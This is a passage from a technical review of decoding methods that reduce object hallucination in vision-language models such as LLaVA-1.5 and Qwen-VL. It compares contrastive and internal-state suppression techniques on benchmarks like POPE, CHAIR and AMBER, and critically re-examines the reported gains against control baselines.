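Zhao and colleagues also compared different contrast runs on LLaVA-1.5, which tests their idea more directly than a comparison with ordinary decoding does.

| Contrast run | CHAIR-S, long captions | Recall, long captions | CHAIR-S, captions up to 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
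| None (ordinary sampling) | 54.6 | 72.6 | 24.4 |
| No photograph | 54.6 | 76.6 | 25.4 |
| Random photograph | 46.6 | 76.7 | 21.6 |
| Least similar photograph | 43.8 | 75.0 | 18.0 |

Leaving the image out of the second run had no effect on CHAIR-S in long captions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model trained on images with text behaves abnormally when the image is missing, so the second run gives a distorted version of the prior. The same doubt applies to persistence tests that remove the image.

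According to the paper, a random photograph works about as well as one carefully selected to be the least similar to the original, which would make the method easier to use. In long captions, the random photograph achieved about three quarters of the selected one's reduction, and the remaining difference is small enough to be chance. In short captions, it achieved less than half. A random MSCOCO photograph often contains a person, a chair or a table, so it will sometimes share an object with the original. Still, the paper reports no strong relationship between the similarity of the two photographs and the size of the improvement, so the advantage of the least similar one may not be reliable.

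With LLaVA-1.5 and long captions, the earlier contrastive methods had a worse CHAIR-S than ordinary sampling. The noisy-image method of Leng and colleagues scored 59.8, and three others scored between 57.0 and 57.6. All four methods' captions mentioned more of the real objects than ordinary sampling's did, with recall between 74.2 and 75.6, but only the cross-image method improved both CHAIR-S and recall.

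### Results on questions

For POPE, Zhao and colleagues averaged F1 over three collections of photographs. The table shows how many points the method added in each setting.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 4.98 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| InstructBLIP, larger version | 6.21 | 6.40 | 4.27 |
| LLaVA-Next | 2.75 | 3.15 | 2.89 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.34 | 2.25 | 2.10 |
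| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.12 | 2.34 | 1.63 |

Every score improved, and the newer models kept more of the benefit here than on captions. For Qwen2.5-VL, F1 rose from 83.12 to 84.75 in the adversarial setting and from 85.66 to 88.00 in the popular setting. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the popular setting because answers about common objects should be especially vulnerable to priors.

The adversarial setting had the smallest gain for four of the five models, although it should be even more vulnerable because its questions are about objects that usually accompany the things in the picture. The way the method works may explain this. In a caption, the words "on the desk" are part of the preceding text, so they make "computer" more likely in both runs, and the subtraction can remove the effect. With a POPE question, the desk is in the photograph and not in the text. The unrelated photograph doesn't have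 a desk, so the association between desks and computers appears in only one of the runs.

The subtraction can then make the error worse. Suppose that with the picture of the office without a computer, "yes" scores 3.0 and "no" scores 2.5, because the desk suggests a computer. With a photograph of a beach, the scores are 1.0 and 3.0. At α = 1, the new scores are 5.0 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no", which makes the false answer far more probable. Since F1 rose overall, such cases must be less common than those in which the method helps. But they show that comparison with an unrelated photograph isolates only the expectations that come from the text. Expectations triggered by objects in the picture are also learned priors, and the method can strengthen them as if they were evidence.

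Results were similar on AMBER, a benchmark of 1,004 pictures that combines captions with 14,216 yes-or-no questions about objects, their attributes and their relationships. The cross-image method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 47.7% to 34.8%. Mentions of objects on AMBER's list of typical hallucinations, probably its closest measure of harmful priors, fell by half, from 4.4% of all objects mentioned to 2.2%. On the questions, F1 rose only from 71.2 to 73.1, and a method that uses misleading instructions did slightly better, with 73.4. The cross-image method seems most useful when there is a lot of preceding text, as its design would suggest.

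### Whether the text stays fluent

Zhao and colleagues introduced the threshold because they worried that suppressing every prior would damage the writing. To choose its value, they looked at the distribution of D across the words of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, then tried different thresholds on the 500 photographs reserved for that purpose. Lowering the threshold would apply the subtraction at more positions. They found that −4 worked best, and concluded that keeping the essential priors ensures fluent and coherent text.

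However, that experiment measured CHAIR, which does not assess grammar. The result is evidence that leaving some positions alone reduces false objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions. It is unclear whether −4 is also the best threshold for a model such as Qwen2.5-VL, since a model that responds more strongly to pictures will have larger values of D.

None of the paper's four benchmarks measures fluency. Researchers could have measured it by asking people to rate the captions, as Li and colleagues did for the original text-only method, or by calculating the captions' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a separate language model. The closest substitute is the caption-quality score in DetailCaps, which rose from 52.6 to 55.8 for LLaVA-1.5. It compares the objects, attributes and relationships in a caption with those in reference captions written by GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini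 1.5 Pro, so a caption that named all of these in broken English could still score well.

The paper includes two pairs of complete captions. Both cross-image captions are grammatical and easy to read, which shows that the method can produce fluent text, but two selected examples can't establish how often it does. In one pair, the caption from ordinary sampling describes a party around a long dining table with a laptop nearby, while the cross-image caption describes adults and children eating in a classroom. The cross-image caption still mentions chips that aren't in the image, an error Zhao and colleagues attribute to an ambiguous picture. It also says that some of the adults appear to be politicians, a guess that CHAIR cannot check.

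Most of the grammar should survive even without the threshold, because when the picture has no bearing on the next word, the two runs give similar scores and the subtraction changes little. Very rare words are an exception, since their scores can differ greatly between the runs while hardly affecting D, but the plausibility constraint excludes them. The threshold may therefore contribute less to fluency than the paper suggests. Testing this would require comparing the fluency of captions written with and without the threshold.

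Part of the improvement over ordinary sampling may come from the plausibility constraint rather than the subtraction, because the constraint alone makes sampling more cautious. Greedy decoding would have been a stricter baseline.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that caution isn't the whole explanation. CHAIR-S stayed at 54.6 in the run without a photograph, so if that run used the same constraint, the constraint alone can't account for the reduction. Zheng and colleagues, who also used 500 MSCOCO photographs, measured a CHAIR-S of 52.2 for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, well above the cross-image method's 43.8. Their photographs and instructions may have differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

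## Other experiments in selective suppression

The cross-image method compares two runs at every word to set how much to subtract. Other methods use different signals, such as the word's position in the sentence, the model's uncertainty, or the part of the model that contributes the expectation. All of them are meant to weaken harmful priors and keep useful ones.

### Suppressing only some of the words

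Researchers discovered that suppression can damage grammar well before the current vision-language models existed. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, were working on conversation models that answered too many messages with "I don't know". That reply is plausible after almost anything, so a model that picks the most probable reply will pick it often. They ranked replies by a different score:

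score = log p(reply | message) − λ × log p(reply)

The second term measures how probable the reply is without the message, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. But this penalised good grammar as well as dull replies, and some of the output was ungrammatical. The researchers therefore penalised only the first few words, which have the most effect on whether a reply is generic. Later words depend more on grammar and less on the message.

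This rule is based on the assumption that harmful priors act early, which is reasonable for short replies. But in long descriptions of photographs, objects that aren't in the picture tend to be mentioned late, so a penalty on the first few words would miss many of them.

*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* uses the model's uncertainty instead, measured as the entropy of its next-word probabilities. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. Summary words that the article didn't support were more likely where entropy was high, perhaps because a model falls back on common words when it is unsure. The method changes decoding only when entropy is above a set threshold. It then subtracts from each candidate word's log-probability a share of the log-probability given by a model that hasn't seen the article.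 On a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, this made unsupported words less probable and kept about the same overlap with the reference summaries.

Such a rule should preserve much of the grammar, because a model's grammatical predictions are usually confident. But the method has no effect when a false prediction is also confident, such as that a five-legged dog has four legs.

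### Setting the strength from the gap between two runs

Shi and colleagues' context-aware decoding contrasts a run that includes the document with one that omits it, using the same contrast strength for every word. In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) instead set the strength for each word to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the document and the model's memory lead to the same next word, the divergence is near zero and the method changes little, but it subtracts more when they conflict. Wang, Prasad and colleagues reported question-answering accuracy about 14 percentage points higher, on average, than with a fixed strength. Like the fixed-strength version, the method can weaken a correct prior when the document is wrong.

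Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation*, kept the strength fixed but gave the contrast run a random source sentence, much as the cross-image method uses an unrelated photograph. Translation models sometimes write a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. Such a sentence is nearly as probable with the random source as with the real one, so the subtraction lowers its score sharply.

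Combined with a similar penalty for writing in the wrong language, the method cut the number of very poor translations by 67% to 83% on average across 57 translation directions. The researchers counted a translation as very poor if it shared very few characters with a reference translation. This is good evidence that more of the output was related to the source, but it doesn't show whether fluency changed.

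Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, compare predictions with and without the image, but they adjust the strength in the opposite direction from *AdaCAD*. They subtract more when the two runs agree. For each word they calculate γ (gamma), the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions, and set the contrast strength as follows:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the strength is close to 0.8 when the image greatly changes the prediction and close to 1.6 when the image barely changes it.

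*AdaCAD* takes agreement between the runs to mean that there is no conflict to resolve, while *NoLan* takes it to mean that the model may be ignoring the picture. Either can be true, because the runs agree both when the picture confirms the model's expectation and when the picture has no effect.

Ren and colleagues based their rule on LLaVA-1.5's answers to POPE questions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two runs averaged 0.28 when the model was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and a larger version of the model answers "seven" with or without the picture.

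Errors tend to go with small gaps, but the formula changes the strength only slightly in response. The average divergences for right and wrong answers correspond to strengths of about 1.45 and 1.59. Most of the benefit came from subtracting even at a fixed strength. In the adversarial setting on MSCOCO photographs, a fixed strength of 1 raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 83.2%, and the variable strength raised it to 83.8%.

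### Two kinds of error in one score

Ren and colleagues also tested whether poor vision could explain the errors. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder comes from a model that matches images with text. For the questions LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, they had that original model judge whether the object was in the picture. It was right 83.0% of the time, and the researchers concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's priors.

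However, the reported precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so answering "yes" every time would have been almost as accurate. The encoder correctly rejected only about 15% of the absent objects. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the encoder detects objects the model fails to report, but weak evidence about objects the model invents.

The same distinction affects the main results, because accuracy combines false objects with missed ones. In POPE's random setting, the published precision and recall imply these counts, out of 1,500 questions about absent objects and 1,500 about present ones:

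| Model | Absent objects wrongly confirmed | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93 → 32 | 408 → 358 |
| InstructBLIP | 267 → 43 | 312 → 387 |
| Qwen2-VL | 41 → 33 | 341 → 273 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 → 96 | 481 → 245 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL made fewer false claims and missed fewer objects. InstructBLIP made far fewer false claims but missed more of the objects that were there. Qwen2.5-VL missed fewer objects but wrongly confirmed twelve times as many absent ones. Its accuracy still rose from 83.7% to 88.6%, but if we count only objects that aren't in the picture as hallucinations, the method made this model worse. With a fixed strength of 1, it wrongly confirmed only 19 absent objects.

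Stronger suppression can also lose more correct answers than it gains. When the fixed strength was raised from 1 to 3, InstructBLIP gave about 16 fewer false confirmations but missed about 71 more of the objects that were present.

These comparisons use ordinary sampling as the baseline, which makes the contribution of the subtraction hard to judge. Subtraction also sharpened the probabilities, reducing the entropy from 4.19 to 0.79 on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of varied questions about images. Ren and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign of confidence and better calibration, but a model can be confidently wrong. Sampling from sharper probabilities is also closer to greedy decoding, which may explain part of the gain. *FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 88.5% for LLaVA-1.5 with plain greedy decoding in the random setting on MSCOCO, compared with 87.1% for *NoLan*,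 though the two studies may have worded the questions differently.

In longer answers, *NoLan* subtracts more from later words. The divergence between the two runs averaged 1.36 at the first token and 0.42 at the thirteenth. If the divergence is similar in both directions, the strength of the subtraction rises from about 1.3 to 1.6. This is the opposite of penalising only the opening of a reply. Subtracting more from later words makes sense if the model uses the picture less as the answer goes on, but later words may also depend less on the picture because the sentence already determines them. Ren and colleagues note that many of these later tokens don't name objects.

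They didn't measure fluency, and the method has no plausibility constraint to exclude absurd words. Some of their sample captions read oddly. One contains the sentence "The horse has a large eyeglasses", and another describes coffee mugs that cover "some ears". On MM-Vet, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 31.1 to 33.3, so any damage to the writing didn't outweigh the other improvements.

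On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the share of hallucinated answers fell from 76% to 68%, a drop of about eight answers. Scores rose for attributes and nonexistent objects but fell for comparisons, spatial relations and descriptions of the whole scene. Each category has so few questions that these differences could be due to chance.

### Reusing earlier predictions

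*Residual Decoding* uses the scores from earlier in the current run, so it doesn't need a second one. A model may give the right answer a high score before it has to answer. In one illustration, a model gives the right option, D, a high score while writing "The answer is", but after the colon it gives C a higher score and answers C.

To choose each word, the method takes these steps:

1. Take the most probable candidates for the next word, and look up their probabilities at each of the preceding steps.
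2. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each earlier step and the one after it.
3. Find where the divergence is lowest, and keep the steps from there to the present.
4. Average the candidates' scores over those steps, giving more weight to steps where the model was confident.
5. Blend this average with the current scores.

Across 200 POPE questions, the divergence fell almost to zero and then rose. The researchers interpret the low point as the stage where the meaning has settled, and the later rise as the effect of sentence templates and alternative wordings. They consider the later stage more vulnerable to language priors, but include it in the average because it may contain useful information.

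The reported gains over regular decoding average 7.84% in accuracy and 8.01% in F1 across three models. The method can help when a false answer appears late, as in the example with options C and D. If the prior favoured the false answer from the start, as it might with "seven" dwarfs, averaging would reinforce the error.

The method may also make the text less fluent, because a score from an earlier step was computed for a different position in the sentence. It uses the plausibility constraint to limit this problem.

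### Removing part of the internal state

Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, argue that subtracting priors uniformly does harm because priors are often right. They study the hidden state, the list of numbers in a model's last layer that it uses to score possible next words.

They first collected hidden states from ordinary decoding. To test whether another state was normal, they measured its average distance from its nearest neighbours in this collection. They set the cut-off so that 5% of LLaVA-1.5's ordinary states counted as abnormal. They then calculated the hidden states that would correspond to different contrast strengths, with these numbers of abnormal states out of 3,000:

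| Contrast strength | Noisy image | Misleading instruction | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 515 | 416 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 2,589 | 679 | 210 |
| 0.75 | 2,999 | 1,175 | 285 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1,887 | 402 |

They also found that contrast with a noisy image lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points in all three POPE settings. They conclude that uniform suppression makes the output worse, even when the prior and the image agree, because it pushes states away from their normal region.

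The measurements don't establish that abnormal states cause errors. At a strength of 1, every state with the noisy image was abnormal, yet accuracy fell by no more than two points. The misleading instruction also made most states abnormal at that strength, but the method that uses it was more accurate than ordinary decoding in every POPE setting. Contrastive decoding also combines the two sets of scores after the model has calculated them. It doesn't put the combined state back into the model, which calculates the next word from the text as usual.

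The POPE results don't isolate cases where the prior was right, either, since each setting mixes present and absent objects. In the same study, contrast with a noisy image reduced the share of AMBER captions that mentioned a false object from 47.9% to 38.1%, so uniform suppression evidently isn't always harmful.

Zhuang and colleagues' own method removes only part of the hidden state. Before decoding, they give the model 50 text prompts with a blank image and find the five directions along which the resulting states vary most. They treat these directions as the language prior. For each word, they take the part of the state that lies along these directions, called its projection, and remove a share of it:

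new state = state − α × tanh(λH) × (1 − c) × projection

H is the entropy of the next-word probabilities, so the method has little effect when one word has most of the probability. The other term, c, is the cosine of the angle between the state and its projection, which measures how closely they align. The method changes the state only along the five directions, but those directions may also carry useful information.

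The value of c is the length of the projection divided by the length of the whole state, so it is high whenever the five directions make up most of the state. Zhuang and colleagues interpret a high c as agreement between the prior and the picture, but it could also mean that the picture has had little effect. If α is 1, the method removes at most 70% of the projection when c is 0.3 and at most 10% when c is 0.9, so it could suppress the prior least where the prior is most dominant.

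The best evidence for selective suppression comes from a version without the uncertainty term. In POPE's random setting, this version rarely confirmed absent objects, but it also denied many that were present. The published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed only about 74% of present objects with this version, compared with 88% in ordinary decoding and at least 85% with the full method. Overall accuracy also fell below that of ordinary decoding. Suppressing the projection even when the model was confident evidently removed a lot of correct information.

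The full method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.9% to 90.6% in the random setting and from 80.2% to 84.6% in the adversarial setting, although another table in the paper lists the 84.6% figure as 83.9%. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the gains were 0.3 and 3.1 points, respectively.

On captions, CHAIR-S fell from 47.4% to 26.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 33.6% to 26.8% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's precision rose but its F1 fell from 67.7 to 66.2, which implies that its recall dropped from about 58% to 55%. Some of its reduction in CHAIR-S may therefore have come from mentioning fewer objects. That explanation doesn't apply to LLaVA-1.5, whose F1 rose from 65.0 to 77.4.

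However, the baseline for LLaVA-1.5 is unusually high. Its CHAIR-I was 23.5% before the intervention, whereas Guo and colleagues measured 14.8% for the same model with greedy decoding. Comparisons with other methods are also unreliable. Zhuang and colleagues found that contrast with a noisy image raised Qwen3-VL's CHAIR-S from 33.6% to 38.4%, while Guo and colleagues found that the same method lowered it from 57.4% to 26.6%.

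On AMBER, the method cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object from 47.9% to 35.1%. This is almost the same as the cross-image method's result, and the captions covered slightly more of the objects in the pictures. Zhuang and colleagues claim that their method doesn't sacrifice coherence, but POPE, CHAIR and AMBER don't measure coherence. The two sample captions are readable, though one has a minor grammatical slip.

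### Weakening a feed-forward layer

*FADE* also acts inside the model, but at an earlier stage. In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from other positions in the text and image, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the model's running internal state. Earlier research found that feed-forward networks store facts learned in training, which makes them a plausible source of learned priors.

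Guo and colleagues measured how far each part moved LLaVA-1.5's scores towards the right answer by applying the logit lens before and after it on 50 adversarial POPE questions. In the table, positive numbers are movements towards the right answer and negative numbers are movements away from it.

| Model's answer | Attention, all layers | Feed-forward, all layers | Feed-forward, layers 16–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
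| Right (40 questions) | +1.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |
| Wrong (10 questions) | +0.8 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

They conclude that attention gathers visual evidence, while feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 introduce language priors that can override it. But when the model was right, the same networks also moved the scores most strongly towards the right answer. Useful and harmful effects seem to arise in the same layers, so choosing a layer doesn't separate them.

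The figures don't establish that learned priors caused the wrong answers, either. If a model answers wrongly, some part of it must have favoured the wrong answer. A feed-forward network processes information that attention has gathered from the image, so a misread shape could produce the same result. Repeating the analysis without the image would have helped distinguish a prior from a misreading of the image. The sample of ten wrong answers is also very small.

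The method multiplies the output of one feed-forward network by 1 − α, so α here is the share removed rather than a contrast strength. It needs no training, whereas Zhang and Veselovsky had to retrain layers to overcome a prior. It adds only 3% to the running time because the model doesn't have to run twice. However, although the method targets a specific layer, it weakens that layer equally for every word, whatever the picture shows.

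The best setting depended heavily on the task. In LLaVA-1.5, Guo and colleagues removed 60% of the output at layer 18 for POPE and all of the output at layer 20 for captions. For MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, they removed only 2% at layer 17. They chose these settings by comparing scores on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new tasks.

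Their caption tests also provide limited support for the proposed location of the prior. In the range of layers that supposedly introduces harmful priors, removing the feed-forward output reduced CHAIR-S only at layers 20 and 21, and increased it at layers 16, 17, 18 and 19. Layer 18 had shifted particularly strongly towards wrong answers on POPE, but removing its output raised CHAIR-S from 49.8% to 54.0%.

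At layer 20, CHAIR-S fell to 46.6%, which is 16 fewer captions with a false object out of 500, a difference small enough to be chance. Recall fell from 80.6% to 78.7%, and the captions became slightly shorter. InstructBLIP's CHAIR-S fell much more, from 63.4% to 49.2%, and its recall barely changed. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5's average F1 across three collections of photographs rose only from 85.97 to 86.31.

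The effect was small or negative in newer models. CHAIR-S fell from 57.4% to 55.8% for Qwen3-VL, stayed at 36.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and rose from 29.2% to 31.0% for InternVL3. Guo and colleagues suggest that stronger models have highly optimised priors that an intervention can easily disrupt. This is possible, but the settings may also have transferred poorly from LLaVA-1.5.

MME provides clearer evidence of damage to useful abilities. When the researchers removed half the output at layer 18, close to the best setting for POPE, LLaVA-1.5's perception score fell from 1,506 to 1,431. Its cognition score, which covers tasks such as commonsense reasoning, calculation and translation, was 363 when they removed 1% of the output and 291 when they removed half. A setting that slightly improves yes-or-no answers about objects can make the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

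Guo and colleagues didn't measure fluency, though removing all the output of a feed-forward network could plausibly affect it. GPT-4's average rating of LLaVA-1.5's answers on MMHal-Bench was almost unchanged (2.09 compared with 2.05). This is mild evidence that the answers remained usable, but the ratings measure accuracy and informativeness rather than writing quality.

### The methods side by side

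The results in the table come from different models, tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Where researchers didn't test fluency directly, the last column gives the nearest available measure or observation. A blank cell means there was none.

| Method | When it suppresses | Where it acts | Change in errors | Fluency or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue penalty | First few words | Scores of replies | | Some ungrammatical replies when the penalty covered every word |
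| Mutual information for summaries | When the model is uncertain | Word scores | Unsupported words less probable | Similar overlap with reference summaries |
| Context-aware decoding | Every word, fixed strength | Word scores | Fewer errors when the document contradicts memory | |
| *AdaCAD* | More when the two runs differ | Word scores | Accuracy about 14 points above fixed strength | |
| Source-contrastive translation | Every word, fixed strength | Word scores | Very poor translations down 67% to 83% | |
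| *NoLan* (Ren and colleagues) | More when the two runs agree | Word scores | LLaVA-1.5, adversarial POPE accuracy: 79.0% → 83.8% | GPT-4 grades on MM-Vet: 31.1 → 33.3 |
| *Residual Decoding* | Every word, using selected earlier steps | Word scores | Average accuracy up 7.84% | |
| Subspace method (Zhuang and colleagues) | More when the model is uncertain and c is low | Last hidden state | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S: 47.4% → 26.2% | |
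| *FADE* (Guo and colleagues) | Every word, fixed strength | One feed-forward network | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S: 49.8% → 46.6% | GPT-4 ratings on MMHal-Bench: 2.05 → 2.09 |

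## Controlled re-tests of the reported gains

Leng and colleagues measured their main POPE gains against ordinary sampling, as several later studies of suppression did. A method can beat that baseline without weakening any prior, so researchers also need to compare it with controls, which are changes to decoding that share one of the method's side effects but don't use a contrast run. If a control does just as well, the gain probably doesn't depend on the contrast run.

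Two studies ran such controls on questions and captions. A third measured directly whether the subtraction favours objects that are in the picture.

### Four ways to build a contrast run

The three studies cover four methods, which differ mainly in how they build the contrast run. Leng and colleagues' visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds heavy noise to the photograph.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the photograph but changes the instruction, for instance by telling the model that it is "a confused objects detector". *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) argues that this makes the model less certain how the text and photograph fit together, so it relies more on which objects usually appear together. Subtracting the resulting predictions from the normal ones should remove that tendency.

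The other two methods change which parts of the picture the model can use. LLaVA-1.5 receives a photograph as 576 image tokens. For the contrast run, *Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID, 2024) keeps the 100 that receive the least attention in an early layer and drops the rest. AvisC, from *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024), keeps the tokens that receive unusually high attention and blanks out the others. The theory is that a few "blind" tokens attract too much attention, while less prominent ones often hold the details.

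SID and AvisC make nearly opposite assumptions about which tokens are uninformative. If both methods performed well, it would be hard to explain both results with either assumption alone.

### Answering "yes" more often

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding answered "yes" to only 39.2% of POPE's questions in the random setting on MSCOCO photographs, although "yes" is the right answer to half of them. The model missed many objects and rarely reported one that was absent, so almost any change that made it say "yes" more often would raise its accuracy.

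VCD pushes the final answer towards "yes" because it subtracts a contrast run that leans towards "no". The contrast run is supposed to bring out false expectations, but it answered "yes" only 28.2% of the time, apparently because the noise added to the image hid the objects.

The researchers compared VCD and SID with two controls without a contrast run. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the model gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. All results in the table use greedy decoding. The approximate counts are out of 1,500 questions about absent objects and 1,500 about present ones, and are derived from the published accuracies and shares of "yes" answers.

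| Decoding | Accuracy, random | Absent objects confirmed, random | Present objects missed, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Absent objects confirmed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 32 | 356 | 83.6% | 135 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 117 | 225 | 81.9% | 318 |
| SID | 87.9% | 68 | 296 | 82.3% | 234 |
| Added instruction | 87.6% | 39 | 333 | 83.7% | 155 |
| Forced "yes" | 89.6% | 69 | 243 | 83.6% | 248 |

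VCD raised accuracy in the random setting because it missed fewer objects, but it also confirmed more than three times as many absent ones. In the adversarial setting, accuracy fell because the extra false claims outnumbered the additional objects it found. If we count only claims about absent objects as hallucinations, VCD increased hallucinations in both settings. Forcing a "yes" in close cases gave higher accuracy than VCD in both settings.

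The original results for VCD show the same pattern. Calculated from the precision and recall that Leng and colleagues published for the adversarial setting, the number of absent objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed rose from about 223 with ordinary sampling to 323 with VCD, while accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%. InstructBLIP's false confirmations instead fell from about 410 to 304. A shift towards "yes" can't explain that improvement, though more cautious sampling might.

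On photographs from GQA, another collection, LLaVA-1.5 already answered "yes" about half the time, so shifting its answers towards "yes" reduced accuracy. In the popular setting, accuracy fell from 84.0% with greedy decoding to 82.5% with VCD and 79.8% with the forced "yes", so the two interventions are not equivalent. The control is also not completely arbitrary, since it uses the model's uncertainty to decide which answers to change. The experiment shows that a shift towards "yes" is enough to produce the gains on MSCOCO, but it does not rule out other effects of VCD.

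### The plausibility constraint on its own

The second set of controls tested the rule that excludes improbable words. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 is asked whether a picture contains a mobile phone, and it gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would produce "yes" about one time in eleven. The usual cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, or 9.1% here, so the rule removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly.

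With two possible answers, only the leading one remains when its probability is above about 91%. In closer cases, both remain and sampling can still pick the less probable one, so the constraint doesn't fully turn sampling into greedy decoding.

The next table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MSCOCO questions when Yin and colleagues applied the constraint without any subtraction.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
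|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| VCD, sampled | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| ICD, sampled | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| SID, sampled | 86.6% | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

ICD's accuracy is the same as the constraint's alone, which suggests that its subtraction changed hardly any answers. VCD is more accurate than the constraint in the random and popular settings, so the claim that the constraint explains nearly all the gains is too strong there. But these are also the settings where answering "yes" more often helps. Neither VCD nor SID came close to the accuracy of greedy decoding in the adversarial setting.

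The choice of baseline also matters on MME. LLaVA-1.5's perception score was 1,282 with sampling, 1,362 with VCD, 1,392 with the constraint alone and 1,475 with greedy decoding. VCD appears to help when compared with sampling, but adding it to greedy decoding lowered the perception score to 1,390 and the cognition score from 350 to 295. In captions, greedy decoding had a CHAIR-S of 21.6, which rose to 25.4 with VCD and 24.9 with SID.

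*Self-Introspective Decoding* (SID) did use a greedy baseline, and it reports that SID raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 88.8% to 89.5% in the random setting, from 82.8% to 85.1% in the popular setting and from 79.1% to 83.2% in the adversarial setting. Yin and colleagues instead found a small gain in the random setting and losses in the other two. Greedy decoding scored 4.5 points higher in their adversarial setting than in the SID paper's, so the two studies must have differed in their questions or set-up.

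SID's largest reported gain, in the adversarial setting, may also be unreliable. Its accuracies and F1 scores together imply that SID confirmed about 91% of present objects in the random and popular settings but only 77% in the adversarial setting. POPE asks the same questions about present objects in all three settings, so either the adversarial accuracy or the adversarial F1 score is probably wrong. The smaller gains in the other two settings don't have this problem.

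### Whether the subtraction depends on the error

A method could make a model answer "yes" more often and also make it better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre and colleagues tested this by comparing how the subtraction in contrastive decoding affects true and false "yes" answers.

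The researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 9,000 POPE questions and kept those it answered "yes" to with greedy decoding. About 3,450 of these answers were correct and about 260 were hallucinations. For each question, they subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes" in both the real run and the contrast run. The difference between the two results is how far contrastive decoding moves the answer towards "yes" at α = 1.

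A selective method should make "yes" less likely when the object is absent and leave correct answers unchanged. The selectivity score is the probability that the method moves a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct "yes". A score of 0.5 means the method is no more selective than chance.

| Method | Selectivity score | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct answers | Hallucinations moved towards "yes" |
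|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's score can't be distinguished from chance, and it reinforced almost every hallucination. ICD moved the average hallucination in the right direction, but only by 0.17. Half the answers had a lead of more than 3.16, so a shift that small would rarely change one.

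SID's score is better than chance because it raised the correct answers more than the false ones. This difference does not correct a false "yes" on POPE, where the only alternative is "no", but it would matter if the model were choosing between a true object and a false one at the same place in a sentence.

Bendre and colleagues also checked whether their test could have missed a useful effect. They built an artificial shift from an estimate of whether each object was present, and it scored about 0.89. They then added small amounts of selective correction to each method's own shift. The test could detect corrections 9 to 24 times smaller than the shift's average size, so VCD's low score is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test.

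The model contains information that a selective method could use. The researchers trained simple classifiers on its internal states and found that by layer 8 they could reliably detect whether an object was present, and by layer 12 whether the model would hallucinate. Measured at each layer with the logit lens, VCD's shift was close to zero through layer 12, reached almost 18 at layer 19, and fell to 3.32 by the last layer. The shift therefore peaked seven layers after the classifiers could predict a hallucination.

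This difference in timing is weak evidence by itself, as Bendre and colleagues acknowledge, because a change in later layers can still use information from earlier ones. A better explanation for the lack of selectivity is that the contrast runs also contain much of the information about which objects are present, so subtracting them removes some of the evidence from the picture. A classifier could separate present from absent objects with a score of 0.777 in VCD's contrast run, 0.799 in SID's and 0.940 in ICD's (0.5 is chance). ICD's score is especially high because its contrast run receives the original photograph.

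The researchers also replaced the contrast run with a constant. They added it to the "yes" score for every question, so the correction could not depend on the picture.

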